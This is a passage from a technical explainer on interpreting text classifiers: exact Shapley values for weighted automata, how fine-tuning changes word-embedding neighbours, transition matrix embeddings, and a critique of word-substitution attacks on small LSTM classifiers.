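|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
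| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The three forms measure different things about the same model. The conditional form gives "Hong" a nonzero score even though the model doesn't use it, because knowing "Hong" is enough to predict "Kong". The other two forms give "Hong" zero, but they run the model on texts such as "Hong York" that never occur.

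### Exact values for a weighted automaton

A text of 20 words has more than a million possible sets of kept words, and both averaging forms also average over random texts, so researchers usually estimate Shapley values by sampling. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* that the conditional form can be computed exactly for weighted automata. They assumed that the texts come from a Markov chain, where the probability of each word depends only on the word before it.

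The 2025 paper by Marzouk and colleagues adds the other two forms and allows texts from a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and produces a word at each step. The table shows how hard the exact computation is for a weighted automaton.

| Source of the random texts | Baseline and interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Independent words | polynomial time | polynomial time |
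| Markov chain | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Hidden Markov model | polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Finite collection of texts | polynomial time | NP-hard |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Here, the input size includes the length of the text and the sizes of the automaton and the vocabulary. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, and #P-hard problems, which involve counting solutions, are at least as hard.

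The polynomial results are possible because the automaton scores a text by multiplying matrices. The simplest case to follow is the interventional form with independent words. Let $p(\sigma)$ be the probability of word $\sigma$, and let

$$\bar{E} = \sum_\sigma p(\sigma) \, \hat{E}_\sigma$$

be the average transition matrix. The average of a product of independent matrices is the product of their averages, so we can put $\bar{E}$ wherever a word is missing. If we keep the first and third words of a three-word text, then

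$$v(\{1,3\}) = I \cdot \hat{E}_{x_1} \cdot \bar{E} \cdot \hat{E}_{x_3} \cdot F$$

With the news vocabulary, this one product replaces an average over 20,317 texts.

We still have to add up the terms for all the sets of kept words. Their weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the size of the set, so we need just one total for each size. For the second word of the three, these totals are the coefficients of a polynomial in $z$, which here is an ordinary variable:

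$$I \, (\bar{E} + z \hat{E}_{x_1}) \, (\hat{E}_{x_2} - \bar{E}) \, (\bar{E} + z \hat{E}_{x_3}) \, F = a_0 + a_1 z + a_2 z^2$$

Each kept word contributes one factor of $z$, so $a_1$ collects the terms in which we keep exactly one of the other two words. The Shapley value is $\frac{1}{3} a_0 + \frac{1}{6} a_1 + \frac{1}{3} a_2$. For one word in a 20-word text and an automaton with 40 states, this method takes about a million multiplications, while evaluating the sets one by one would take tens of billions.

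Marzouk and colleagues' proof covers the more general case. They write the set of kept words as a string, with # at each missing position, so that another automaton can read it and supply the Shapley weights. A hidden Markov model is itself a weighted automaton, because it computes the probability of a text as a product of matrices. One can run two automata together by using pairs of their states, and the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other, gives the matrices for these pairs:

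$$(AB) \otimes (CD) = (A \otimes C)(B \otimes D)$$

A hidden Markov model with 10 states and an automaton with 40 thus combine into one automaton with 400 states.

The conditional form is harder because it divides by the probability of the kept words, which differs from set to set. In a Markov chain, this probability splits into factors that each involve only two neighbouring kept words, but in a hidden Markov model it doesn't, because the hidden states can link words that are far apart.

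The 2025 paper also proves that global versions of the baseline and interventional forms can be computed in polynomial time. These versions average the local value over random texts, but they score a position, such as the third word of ten, rather than a vocabulary word. If the words are independent, the interventional version is zero at every position, because combining words from two random texts gives another random text from the same distribution. Averaging the exact local values over texts that contain a vocabulary word would give that word a score. Unlike the influence score, this average would account for how later words change the word's effect.

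### Why not explain the network directly?

Marzouk and colleagues prove that the same computation, in its interventional form, is NP-hard for recurrent networks that use the rectifier (ReLU) and give a yes-or-no answer, even when the words are independent. Their proof uses the fact that the Shapley values of a text add up to the network's output minus its average output over all texts of that length. A fast algorithm for computing the values could therefore also be used to find out quickly whether the network accepts at least one text of that length. That question is NP-hard, because one can build a network that accepts a string only if it differs from each of several given strings in at most $k$ places, and finding out whether such a string exists is a known NP-hard problem.

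Even the baseline form, which needs no average over texts, is hard to compute for these networks. The proof starts from a weighted vote, in which a proposal passes if its supporters' weights reach a required total. Deciding whether a given player can ever change the result is already hard. A recurrent ReLU network can add up the weights and compare the sum with the required total, and a player's baseline Shapley value is positive only if that player can change the result.

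These theorems do not cover LSTMs directly, and they concern exact values in the worst case, so a sampled estimate may still be useful. They show that, in one precise sense, a weighted automaton is easier to explain than a recurrent network. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that researchers who extracted automata from networks had assumed this without a formal argument.

The exact values describe the automaton, not the LSTM, so they explain the LSTM only to the extent that the two agree. Even when both choose the same topic, they may rely on different words. LRP on the LSTM therefore remains the safer choice for a single title, although its way of dividing credit has less theory behind it.

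Exact Shapley values are more useful when the model itself has the required form. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extends the polynomial-time result for the interventional form to tensor trains, which resemble weighted automata but can use different matrices at each position. Tensor trains include second-order linear recurrent networks, whose next state depends on products of the old state and the input, with no activation function. Shapley values for these networks can be computed exactly without first extracting an automaton. A single Mamba state update has a similar form if its matrices depend only on the current word, but the result doesn't apply to a full Mamba model because it has nonlinear steps between its layers.

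The paper also shows that the work can run in parallel. For example, multiplying neighbouring pairs at the same time reduces the product of 16 matrices from 15 steps to four rounds. But the number of processors in the proof grows with the fifth power of the text's length. For 20 words, that is 3.2 million before accounting for the sizes of the model and the text distribution. The paper is purely theoretical and reports no running times.

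Its last result concerns feed-forward networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing exact Shapley values for them is hard even with one hidden layer, but it takes polynomial time if the layer width is fixed. The method tracks a count for every neuron in a layer at once, so the amount of computation grows like $R^W$, where $W$ is the width and $R$ is the number of active inputs that a neuron needs. With $R = 5$, this factor is 125 for three neurons and about 95 trillion for 20.

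## How do a word's neighbours change when embeddings are trained on a task?

A global score shows how a word moves the decision, but not which other words the network treats the same way. The network's embedding table is one place to look for these. Many classifiers start from standard embeddings and adjust them during training along with their other weights, so comparing each word's nearest neighbours before and after training shows what the task changed.

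With plain gradient descent, the embedding $e_w$ of a word $w$ changes after each batch of texts by

$$e_w \leftarrow e_w - \eta \sum_{t \,:\, w_t = w} \nabla_{x_t} L$$

where $L$ is the classification loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and the sum covers every position in the batch where the word occurs. Words that mostly occur in negative reviews tend to get similar pushes, and words that mostly occur in positive reviews tend to get opposite ones. "Good" and "bad" can start out close together and drift apart.

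Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, published an early example. The network was convolutional, so it looked at short windows of words and had no hidden state. One version held two copies of the word2vec embeddings, and training on film-review sentences changed only one of them. These were the four nearest neighbours in each copy:

| Word | Fixed copy | Trained copy |
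|---|---|---|
| bad | good, terrible, horrible, lousy | terrible, horrible, lousy, stupid |
| good | great, bad, terrific, decent | nice, decent, solid, terrific |
| n't | os, ca, ireland, wo | not, never, nothing, neither |
| ! | 2,500, entire, jez, changer | 2,500, lush, beautiful, terrific |

After training on the task, "good" and "bad" are no longer neighbours, and "n't" is now close to the other negations. The exclamation mark had no word2vec embedding and started from random numbers, so its neighbours before training were arbitrary and those after training came almost entirely from the task.

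### Measuring the overlap

Nobody can read such lists for thousands of words. Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019), in *Embedding Comparator*, present an interactive tool that gives each word a number and sorts the vocabulary by it. If $N_1(w)$ and $N_2(w)$ are the sets of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $w$ in the two embeddings, the local neighbourhood similarity is

$$\text{LNS}(w) = \frac{|N_1(w) \cap N_2(w)|}{|N_1(w) \cup N_2(w)|}$$

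The overlap is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they have no word in common. In Kim's table, the lists for "bad" share three words and contain five different words between them, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. For "good" it is 2/6, or 0.33. The tool uses 50 neighbours by default. Two lists of 50 that share half their words also score 0.33, because together they contain 75 different words.

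Two embeddings trained separately may have different axes or different numbers of dimensions. Rotating an embedding changes the entries of its vectors but not the distances or angles between words. Subtracting a word's vector in one space from its vector in the other therefore means little until the spaces are aligned. The overlap needs no alignment because it compares only lists of words, the neighbours found within each space.

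An embedding keeps the same axes during training, so one could also measure how far each word's vector moved, but that distance doesn't show whether the word's neighbours changed. If "terrible", "horrible" and "lousy" all move together, they remain neighbours, and a word that doesn't move can still lose its neighbours because they moved. The overlap ignores rank within the top 50, so a neighbour that falls from 1st to 50th still counts as shared, while one that falls from 50th to 51st doesn't.

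### What changed in a film-review LSTM

Boggust and colleagues tried the tool on an LSTM with 100 hidden units that classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The network started from 300-dimensional fastText embeddings and trained on 25,000 reviews for three epochs, reaching 84.7% accuracy on the test reviews. Its vocabulary was the 5,000 most frequent words in the reviews, and the comparison covers the 4,891 of them that had fastText embeddings.

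"Bore" was one of the words that changed most. Its fastText neighbours were about carrying and containing, as in "bore a burden". After training, they included "boredom", "boring" and "dull". An embedding table has one vector for all of a word's senses, so training moved that vector towards the sense that mattered in reviews.

"Redeeming" went from positive to negative, which the researchers link to the phrase "no redeeming qualities". At least part of the phrase's sentiment ended up in the embedding of "redeeming", although the word itself is still favourable and the LSTM's recurrent layer could have handled the negation. The network may therefore misread a review that calls a film's ending its redeeming feature.

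The number "7" moved towards positive adjectives because reviewers often give scores out of ten. Proper nouns such as "Vietnam" and "Europe" kept their neighbours, as did "cinematographer". Al-Khatib and El-Beltagy (2019) give a reason to expect this in *A Simple and Effective Approach for Fine Tuning Pre-trained Word Embeddings*. Their method adds the class label to the context that trains an embedding. The label has the strongest effect on words found in only one class, and if a word occurs in several classes, their effects weaken each other.

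The most surprising change was that "generous" became more negative. The case study's researcher looked through the training reviews and found phrases such as "I'm being generous giving this movie 2 stars". This usage could explain the change, but a few phrases don't show how common it was. Counting how often "generous" appears in positive and negative reviews would help, and retraining without the sarcastic examples would test the explanation directly.

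### Does the tool help people find differences?

Boggust and colleagues also ran a study with 15 people who had worked with embeddings. The participants compared embeddings of English books from 1800–1810 with embeddings of books from 1990–2000; they did not examine the LSTM. Each participant used the tool for half of the session and a programming notebook for the other half. Seven started with the tool and eight with the notebook.

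| Average per participant | Embedding Comparator | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first insight | 1 min 16 s | 8 min 13 s |
| Insights | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| Theories | 1.7 | 0.3 |

An insight was a meaningful similarity or difference that the participant pointed out, such as "gay" moving from "happy" to "homosexual". A theory was a proposed reason for an insight, or a wish to check the insight in the original data or models. All three differences were statistically significant.

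The study shows that people notice more differences, and sooner, when software ranks the words for them. But the researchers counted the insights themselves from recordings and did not test whether the theories were right. The notebook came with code for printing a word's neighbours but not for ranking the vocabulary by overlap, and nine participants guessed which words might have changed. Testing a notebook with a ranked list would show how much of the gain came from the interface and how much from the ranking.

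### Embeddings that learn sentiment from the start

Researchers had already put task labels into embeddings before fine-tuning became routine. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, introduced the IMDb dataset and trained embeddings on it with two aims. The vectors had to predict which words occur in the same review, and each word's vector $\phi_w$ also had to predict the review's rating:

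$$P(\text{positive} \mid w) = \sigma(\psi^\top \phi_w + b)$$

The weights $\psi$ are the same for every word, so words from similarly rated reviews receive similar values of $\psi^\top \phi_w$. When the embeddings were trained without the ratings, the nearest neighbours of "ghastly" were "predators", "hideous", "tube", "baffled" and "smack". Adding the ratings changed them to "embarrassingly", "trite", "laughably", "atrocious" and "appalling". But the ratings apply to whole reviews, so training on them can also bring together words with different meanings. For example, "melancholy" gained "happiness" as a neighbour, probably because both words appear in favourable reviews.

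The new neighbours hardly helped classification. When these embeddings were the only features, training them with the ratings raised accuracy on IMDb from 87.30% to 87.44% but lowered it from 87.10% to 84.65% on an older set of 2,000 reviews.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sentiment-Specific Word Embedding for Twitter Sentiment Classification*, used 10 million tweets and took an emoticon in each as its label. They trained a network to tell a real three-word sequence $t$ from a corrupted copy $t^r$, in which a random word replaces the middle one. The network gives each sequence a language score $f_0$ and a sentiment score $f_1$, and the loss combines the two:

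$$\alpha \max\big(0,\, 1 - f_0(t) + f_0(t^r)\big) + (1-\alpha) \max\big(0,\, 1 - \delta f_1(t) + \delta f_1(t^r)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for a positive tweet and −1 for a negative one. The first term preserves ordinary usage, and the second adds sentiment. The mixture worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6.

Tang and colleagues took a list of 3,978 sentiment words and found each word's 100 nearest neighbours on the list. With their embeddings, an average of 77.3% of the neighbours had the same polarity as the word, compared with 66.2% for word2vec and 68.1% for the method of Maas and colleagues. Random neighbours would agree about 55% of the time because two thirds of the listed words are negative, although the researchers give the chance level as 50%.

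In this case, the classifier's F1 score rose from 73.2 with word2vec to 83.7 with the embeddings trained on emoticons. The improvement probably came from the extra labels, since the classifier learned from 3,636 hand-labelled positive and negative tweets and the embeddings added information from millions of emoticons. In Kim's network, the embeddings learned from the same labels as the other layers, and training them raised accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative only from 86.8% to 87.2%.

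### Did the word move, or did its neighbours?

A word that never occurs in the training texts gets no gradient and keeps its original vector. *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces* (Madhyastha, Bansal and colleagues, 2015) shows the effect in a network that analyses grammar. The words "horrible", "poor", "marvelous" and "magnificent" did not occur in its training texts, and in a plot of the trained embeddings they lay apart from all the words that did. Any change in the neighbours of "horrible" would therefore come only from other words moving.

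There is only weak evidence that words with few occurrences move little during training. Madhyastha and colleagues warn that the trained vectors of infrequent words tend to overfit, which implies that they do move, but the researchers did not measure how far. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2018) measured movement in a bidirectional LSTM part-of-speech tagger. Words whose neighbours varied more between word2vec runs generally shifted more during the LSTM's training, and rarer words tend to have these less stable neighbours. Adam, the optimiser Boggust and colleagues used, scales each step by the size of past gradients, so a few occurrences can still move a vector noticeably. Reporting each word's count and the distance it moved would show which neighbour lists deserve attention.

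### Neighbours that change from run to run

Some changes have nothing to do with the task. Wendlandt and colleagues trained word2vec three times on the same newspaper articles about the arts, with different random starting values. On average, two runs shared only four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international". The two lists then contain 16 distinct words, which gives a local neighbourhood similarity of 4/16, or 0.25, so a score that low can arise by chance. *Consistent Alignment of Word Embedding Models* (2017) also reports unstable neighbours on Wikipedia text, with less variation for larger neighbourhoods and frequent words.

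*RPD* (2020) reaches the opposite conclusion using a single distance for the whole embedding. For GloVe, the average distance between runs was 0.059, compared with 0.69 to 0.76 between embeddings from different texts. Both results can be true because, if a word's tenth and eleventh neighbours are almost equally close, a tiny change can swap them and alter the list while the overall distance barely changes.

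A word's neighbours before task training also depend on the settings of the standard embedding. Yang and Mao (2015), in *Supervised Fine Tuning for Word Embedding with Integrated Knowledge*, varied only the size of the context window. The five nearest neighbours of "snake" included "venomous" and "rattlesnake" with a window of five words, and "cobra" and "porcupine" with a window of nine. The two lists have an overlap of 0.43.

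A before-and-after comparison starts from one fixed embedding, so a word's list of neighbours before training is the same in every run. The list after training still depends on the order of the training texts and the starting weights of the other layers. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) found that in four sentiment tasks, changing the order of the training examples altered a simple classifier's predictions about as much as changing the texts used to train its embeddings. The study measured predictions, not neighbours, but its result is a good reason to train the classifier several times, since a change in neighbours is more convincing if it recurs in every run.

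### Patterns that come from the plot

Plots of embeddings reduce hundreds of dimensions to two. A popular method, t-SNE, is designed to keep close neighbours close, but it starts from random positions, and distances across the plot may mean little. Madhyastha and colleagues used it to plot their embeddings before and after training. Each of the four unseen words kept the same vector, yet t-SNE put them in different places in the two plots.

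Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings and found that many distrusted t-SNE for this reason. One had stopped using it because it was possible to "tease apart whatever you want". Some had similar doubts about methods for aligning two spaces. The Embedding Comparator uses principal component analysis by default, which gives the same plot every time and keeps the two directions with the most variance. But two words that look close in the plot can be far apart in the other 298 dimensions. The tool's overlap scores avoid this problem because they use the full vectors.

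### What the embedding table leaves out

Kim also trained a network with fixed embeddings, so every word had an overlap of exactly 1 and "bad" was still the second-nearest neighbour of "good". The network nevertheless classified 86.8% of the two-class film-review sentences correctly, so its later layers must have separated the two words. In the part-of-speech LSTM, fixing the embeddings lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 85.0%. How much of a task is learned in the embeddings therefore differs between networks.

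Later layers can override the similarities in the embedding table. Suppose two words have the embeddings (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the next layer multiplies the first entry by 0 and the second by 10, the words become +1 and −1, so the network treats them as opposites. A third word at (−1, 0.1) has a cosine similarity of −0.98 to the first word, but it also becomes +1, so the network treats those two words as the same.

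An LSTM applies four sets of weights to each embedding, one for the new content and one for each gate, and the result also depends on the hidden state. Finding the words that a recurrent network treats as interchangeable requires comparing how they change its state or output. Transition matrix embeddings from an extracted automaton are meant to capture these changes.

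## Which words does the network treat as alike or different against ordinary usage?

The transition matrices of an extracted automaton record how each word tends to move the LSTM's output. Wei and colleagues compare these matrices with GloVe embeddings, which are learned from general text, to find words that are similar in the network but not in GloVe, or the reverse.

### Turning a transition matrix into an embedding

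A word's transition matrix embedding (TME) is its final matrix, written out row by row as a single vector:

$$e_\sigma[\,j + n(i-1)\,] = \hat{E}_\sigma[i,j]$$

The vector has $n^2$ entries for an automaton with $n$ states. Two words with the same TME move the automaton in the same way from every state. This is stricter than having the same influence score, which averages over the states.

The distances between two words in TME and in GloVe are

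$$d_T(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \frac{\lVert e_{\sigma_1} - e_{\sigma_2} \rVert_2}{n^2}, \qquad d_S(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \frac{\lVert g_{\sigma_1} - g_{\sigma_2} \rVert_2}{D}$$

where $g_\sigma$ is the word's GloVe embedding and $D$ is its length. For example, take an automaton with only two states, "health" and "sport". Suppose "exercise" has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), so it leads mostly to health from either state, while "sports" has the rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9). The entries differ by 0.7, −0.7, 0.5 and −0.5. The root of the summed squares is 1.22, and dividing by four gives a $d_T$ of 0.30. If "therapy" has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), its distance from "exercise" is only 0.035.

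A collaborative pair is close in TME but far apart in GloVe, and an adversarial pair is the reverse:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{collaborative:} \quad & d_T \le \epsilon, \quad d_S \ge \delta \\
\text{adversarial:} \quad & d_T \ge \delta, \quad d_S \le \epsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

The values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ differ between the two definitions, because each letter limits $d_T$ in one and $d_S$ in the other.

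TME captures a word's effect only if the class probabilities change right after it. If "not" does not change them and only affects how the network processes the next few words, its TME will resemble that of "the". The two words could then look like a collaborative pair, although swapping them would reverse the meaning of many sentences.

The distance $d_T$ also ignores how similar the states are. Suppose three states give the health topic probabilities of 0.94, 0.90 and 0.05, and three words each lead to a different one of these states, whatever the current state. Any two of the words are then 0.27 apart in TME, although two of them lead to almost the same probability for health. An automaton with 40 states for seven topics probably has many near-duplicate states. Multiplying each matrix by the state centres first, $\hat{E}_\sigma F$, would avoid the problem, because the distance would then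 compare the expected class probabilities after each word instead of the states it leads to.

### The published pairs

Wei and colleagues give one pair of each kind for every topic in the news data:

| Topic | Collaborative pair | Adversarial pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | lakers, wozniacki | cup, cups |
| World | yemen, gaddafi | yemen, usa |
| US | wildfire, texas | wildfire, tsunami |
| Business | wall, mortgage | wall, behind |
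| Health | therapy, rice | exercise, sports |
| Entertainment | cannes, bieber | diana, williams |
| Science and technology | climate, software | windows, open |

Most of the collaborative pairs are easy to understand. The Lakers are a basketball team and Caroline Wozniacki is a tennis player, but either name is good evidence that a title is about sport. The link between "rice" and "therapy" is less obvious. Titles like Zhang and colleagues' example, "recipes for health roasted leeks", suggest that "rice" may have appeared in the training data mostly in health columns about food.

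The adversarial pairs are words that are similar in general text but indicate different topics in this data. "Wildfire" and "tsunami" are both natural disasters, but here "wildfire" probably indicates US news and "tsunami" world news. "Wall" and "behind" may be close in GloVe because general text mentions ordinary walls, whereas business titles mention Wall Street. "Windows" and "open" may be close because people open windows, but in technology news "Windows" is the operating system.

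The LSTM assigned the real title "exercise helps her age swimmingly" to health with a probability of 98.9%. When the researchers replaced "exercise" with "sports", it assigned the title to sport with a probability of 92.7%. Both versions are about staying healthy, so the network seems to have relied on one word where a person would use the whole sentence.

This is only one short title, and the replaced word comes first. Replacing "exercise" with "sports" may have changed the prediction from health to sport by removing evidence for health or by adding evidence for sport. Running the network on "helps her age swimmingly", and on versions that start with "music" or "friendship", would show which. The substitution also makes the title ungrammatical, because "sports" takes "help", not "helps".

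As further evidence that TME differs from GloVe, Wei and colleagues plotted 350 words in both embeddings with t-SNE and found that the words clustered differently. But they chose the 50 words with the highest influence score for each topic, a score computed from the same transition matrices as TME. Words selected for pushing towards one topic will tend to have similar matrices, so the selection itself produces some of the grouping by topic in the TME plot. A random sample of words would be a fairer test.

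### Are close words in GloVe synonyms?

Wei and colleagues describe adversarial pairs as synonyms that the network treats differently, but their own examples do not fit this description. "Yemen" and "usa" are both countries, but swapping one for the other in a news title would change its meaning. "Cup" and "cups" come closest to a shared meaning, and "exercise" and "sports" partly overlap.

GloVe is an imperfect measure of similarity because it also captures relatedness. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) illustrate the difference with a car, which is similar to a bike but only associated with petrol. They asked 500 English speakers to rate the similarity of 999 word pairs and to disregard association. "Smart" and "dumb" scored 0.6 out of 10, although people readily associate them. The embeddings they tested correlated with the ratings at 0.41 at most, while agreement among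 the raters was 0.67. All the neural embeddings did worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs, which suggests that association distorted their similarity scores.

GloVe embeddings also match human ratings of relatedness better than ratings of similarity. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, compared the original 2014 embeddings with new ones from 2024. For the 300-dimensional versions trained on Wikipedia and newswire, the correlation with relatedness ratings was 0.74 for the old embeddings and 0.69 for the new. The correlation with the similarity ratings from SimLex-999 was 0.37 for the old and 0.34 for the new. The ten pairs on which a version trained mostly on web text disagreed most with the SimLex-999 ratings were all opposites that the embeddings placed close together, such as "agree" and "argue".

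The Stanford NLP Group, which publishes GloVe, warns that measuring the closeness of two words with a single number can be problematic. For example, "man" and "woman" are similar because both describe human beings, yet people often consider them opposites. A small $d_S$ therefore does not show whether two words have the same meaning, belong to the same subject or contrast with each other.

"Ordinary usage" also depends on the corpus and the year. The 2014 GloVe embeddings have no vector for "covid". Carlson and colleagues found that the 2024 embeddings better match human ratings for near-synonyms such as "cemetery" and "graveyard", while the 2014 ones do better on looser associations such as "plane" and "car". So a word pair near a threshold could count as adversarial with one version but not the other.

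A different standard embedding would make the claim about synonyms easier to test. *Embedding Word Similarity with Neural Machine Translation* (2014) found that embeddings from translation networks are organised more by similarity, while embeddings from text in one language are organised more by relatedness. If two words were close in a translation-trained embedding but far apart in TME, that would be stronger evidence that the classifier separates words with the same meaning.

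Relatedness may still be the more useful comparison for a news classifier, since Hill and colleagues suggest that association suits text classification when the classes are subjects such as agriculture or sport. On this view, "wildfire" and "tsunami" are informative because they are related but the network assigns them to different topics. Assigning related words to different topics is often correct, however, and the definition of an adversarial pair does not imply that the network has made a mistake.

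### Do the thresholds separate anything?

Wei and colleagues published collaborative pairs with a $d_T$ of at most 0.012 and a $d_S$ of at least 0.1, and adversarial pairs with a $d_T$ of at least 0.01 and a $d_S$ of at most 0.2. These ranges overlap, so two words with a $d_T$ of 0.011 and a $d_S$ of 0.15 would count as both alike and different to the network. The researchers say they loosened the GloVe limit for adversarial pairs because a strict one would leave only words that are too similar. But to keep the categories apart, the limit for "close" has to be below the limit for "far" in at least one of the two spaces.

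The thresholds also don't fit the stated formula if the automaton has 40 states, as it did in the news extraction. Each row of a transition matrix adds up to one, so two rows can be at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart and two whole matrices at most $\sqrt{80}$, or 8.9. Dividing by 1,600 gives

$$d_T \le \frac{\sqrt{2 \cdot 40}}{40^2} \approx 0.0056$$

Every pair of words would then be close enough for a collaborative pair, and no pair could be far enough apart for an adversarial one. The fixed 40% probability of staying put lowers the maximum distance further, to 0.0034. Wei and colleagues do not say how many states the automaton had for this comparison. With 15 states, distances up to about 0.015 would be possible, so they may have used a smaller automaton or scaled the distances differently.

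The GloVe distance has a similar problem because it is divided by the number of entries in the embedding. A $d_S$ of 0.1 corresponds to an undivided distance of 5 for vectors with 50 entries and 30 for vectors with 300. The paper does not give this number. Anyone reusing the definitions would do better to set the limits by rank, for example by calling the closest 1% of pairs in each space "close" and the farthest half "far".

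Even with sensible limits, a few striking pairs are weak evidence. The news vocabulary contains about 206 million pairs of words, so if one pair in a million met the conditions by chance, there would be about 200 to choose from. The researchers report neither how many pairs met their conditions nor how they selected the 14 in the table. The condition on $d_S$ also rules out few candidates for collaborative pairs, since most pairs of words in a large vocabulary are unrelated.

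### Rare words look alike

The rule for missing rows supplies nearly all of a rare word's matrix, which limits how different two rare words can look. With the news settings and before any extra sentences are added, two words that each occur once have matrices at most 0.84 apart, before dividing by 1,600, if both led the network to the same state. If they led to different states, the maximum is about 2. Two frequent words can be up to 5.4 apart.

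Rare words are therefore much more likely to form collaborative pairs than adversarial ones, whatever the network does with them.

GloVe vectors are also uncertain. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) estimated how precisely the training text determines each vector, and found more uncertainty for infrequent words such as "rigs" than for frequent ones such as "she". The Stanford NLP Group also notes that GloVe vectors vary with word frequency in ways that probably have no linguistic origin, so part of the distance between a common word and a rare one may reflect how often they occur. But a word that is rare in 20,000 news titles, as "rice" may be, can still be common in the billions of words used to train GloVe. For such words, TME is less reliable than GloVe.

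Wei and colleagues do not report how often the words in their pairs occur. Listing the number of observed rows next to each pair would show which pairs reflect the LSTM's behaviour and which may come from the filling rule. One could also extract the automaton several times from different samples of the titles and keep only the pairs that recur.

### Starting a new network from TME

If TME captures what words mean for the task, a new network should learn faster when its word embeddings start from TME. Wei and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the news titles and the toxic comments, with word embeddings initialized from TME, GloVe or random numbers. The networks that started from TME improved fastest in loss and accuracy on the test texts.

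Their accuracy curves include a steep rise. The researchers explain that a network must learn what the embeddings mean for the task before its accuracy can improve quickly, and that TME lets it reach this point sooner.

The comparison is uneven, however, because TME comes from a network already trained on the same task and labels, while GloVe was trained without either. The TME embedding of a word like "stocks" already encodes how strongly the word pushed the first network towards business. The shorter training time also excludes the time needed to train the first LSTM and extract the automaton.

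A fairer baseline would be the embedding table of the first LSTM, which has also learned from the labels and needs no extraction. Another would be a short vector of how often each word appears in each class. If TME beat both, the transition matrices would contain useful information beyond the words' links to the classes. Vector length also matters. A TME from 40 states has 1,600 entries, while published GloVe embeddings have at most 300, so the network that starts from TME could have many more weights in its first layer. The paper doesn't explain whether the researchers equalised the sizes.

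The experiment shows that a TME contains task information that another network can use. It does not test the collaborative pairs, although Wei and colleagues present it as support for them. A direct test would replace "lakers" with "wozniacki" in real titles and check whether the prediction stays the same.

### Changing the decision by swapping words

The second application does use pairs of words. In each test text, Wei and colleagues replaced the one or two words with the largest influence scores, aiming to make the LSTM give a wrong answer. The attack success rate is the share of altered texts that produce a wrong answer.

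The baseline replaced each word with a GloVe neighbour. The other two versions also required the substitute to be at least 0.01 away from the original word in TME. The "weak" version allowed a GloVe distance of up to 0.15 for news and 0.12 for toxic comments, and the "strong" version allowed up to 0.18 for news and 0.20 for toxic comments.

| Substitutes | News, one word | News, two words | Toxic, one word | Toxic, two words |
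|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe neighbours | 17% | 22% | 6% | 11% |
| Weak adversarial pairs | 34% | 46% | 11% | 23% |
| Strong adversarial pairs | 44% | 59% | 15% | 25% |

Adversarial pairs roughly double the success rate, and strong pairs do even better on news. We would expect this if TME identifies words that the LSTM treats differently. But some of the gain may come from replacing words with less similar ones, since the baseline uses a close GloVe neighbour, while an adversarial pair can use any word within the GloVe limit. The strong version relaxes only this limit, and on news that alone adds 10 points for one word and 13 for two.

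Such limits also strongly affect the success of other attacks. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. The newer one, TextFooler, had a higher reported success rate, but it also accepted less similar substitutes. When the researchers applied the same limits to both on short film reviews, the older search method succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under loose limits and 12.0% to 10.6% under strict ones, which they chose so that people would agree that the altered text kept its meaning. Dropping only the strict limit on word distance raised TextFooler's success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%.

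*Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) notes that larger sets of possible substitutes raise an attack's success rate, so a fair comparison has to hold their size fixed. If one substitute changes the decision 17% of the time, at least one of three independent tries would change it 43% of the time, which is almost the rate for strong pairs, without any information from TME. Wei and colleagues describe searching the whole vocabulary for the best pair, but do not say whether they tried several substitutes on the LSTM.

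### When the new answer is correct

A successful attack should mislead the network without changing the correct answer. Suppose an attack changes the title "protests continue in yemen" to "protests continue in usa". The correct topic changes from world news to US news. If the LSTM's prediction changes the same way, it has classified the new title correctly, but the experiment counts the attack as a success. This is a real concern because several of the published adversarial pairs consist of words that should lead to different topics.

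Wei and colleagues acknowledge that strong pairs can change a text's meaning and cause grammatical problems, but maintain that the changed texts still belong to the same class. They do not report asking people to check this.

GloVe neighbours are a poor source of synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the 30 nearest neighbours of words that an attack had replaced in news texts, using a version of GloVe that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in a film review, and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 were mostly unrelated. Ordinary GloVe lacks the correction for antonyms, so the baseline in the news experiment may have changed the meaning of many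 titles too.

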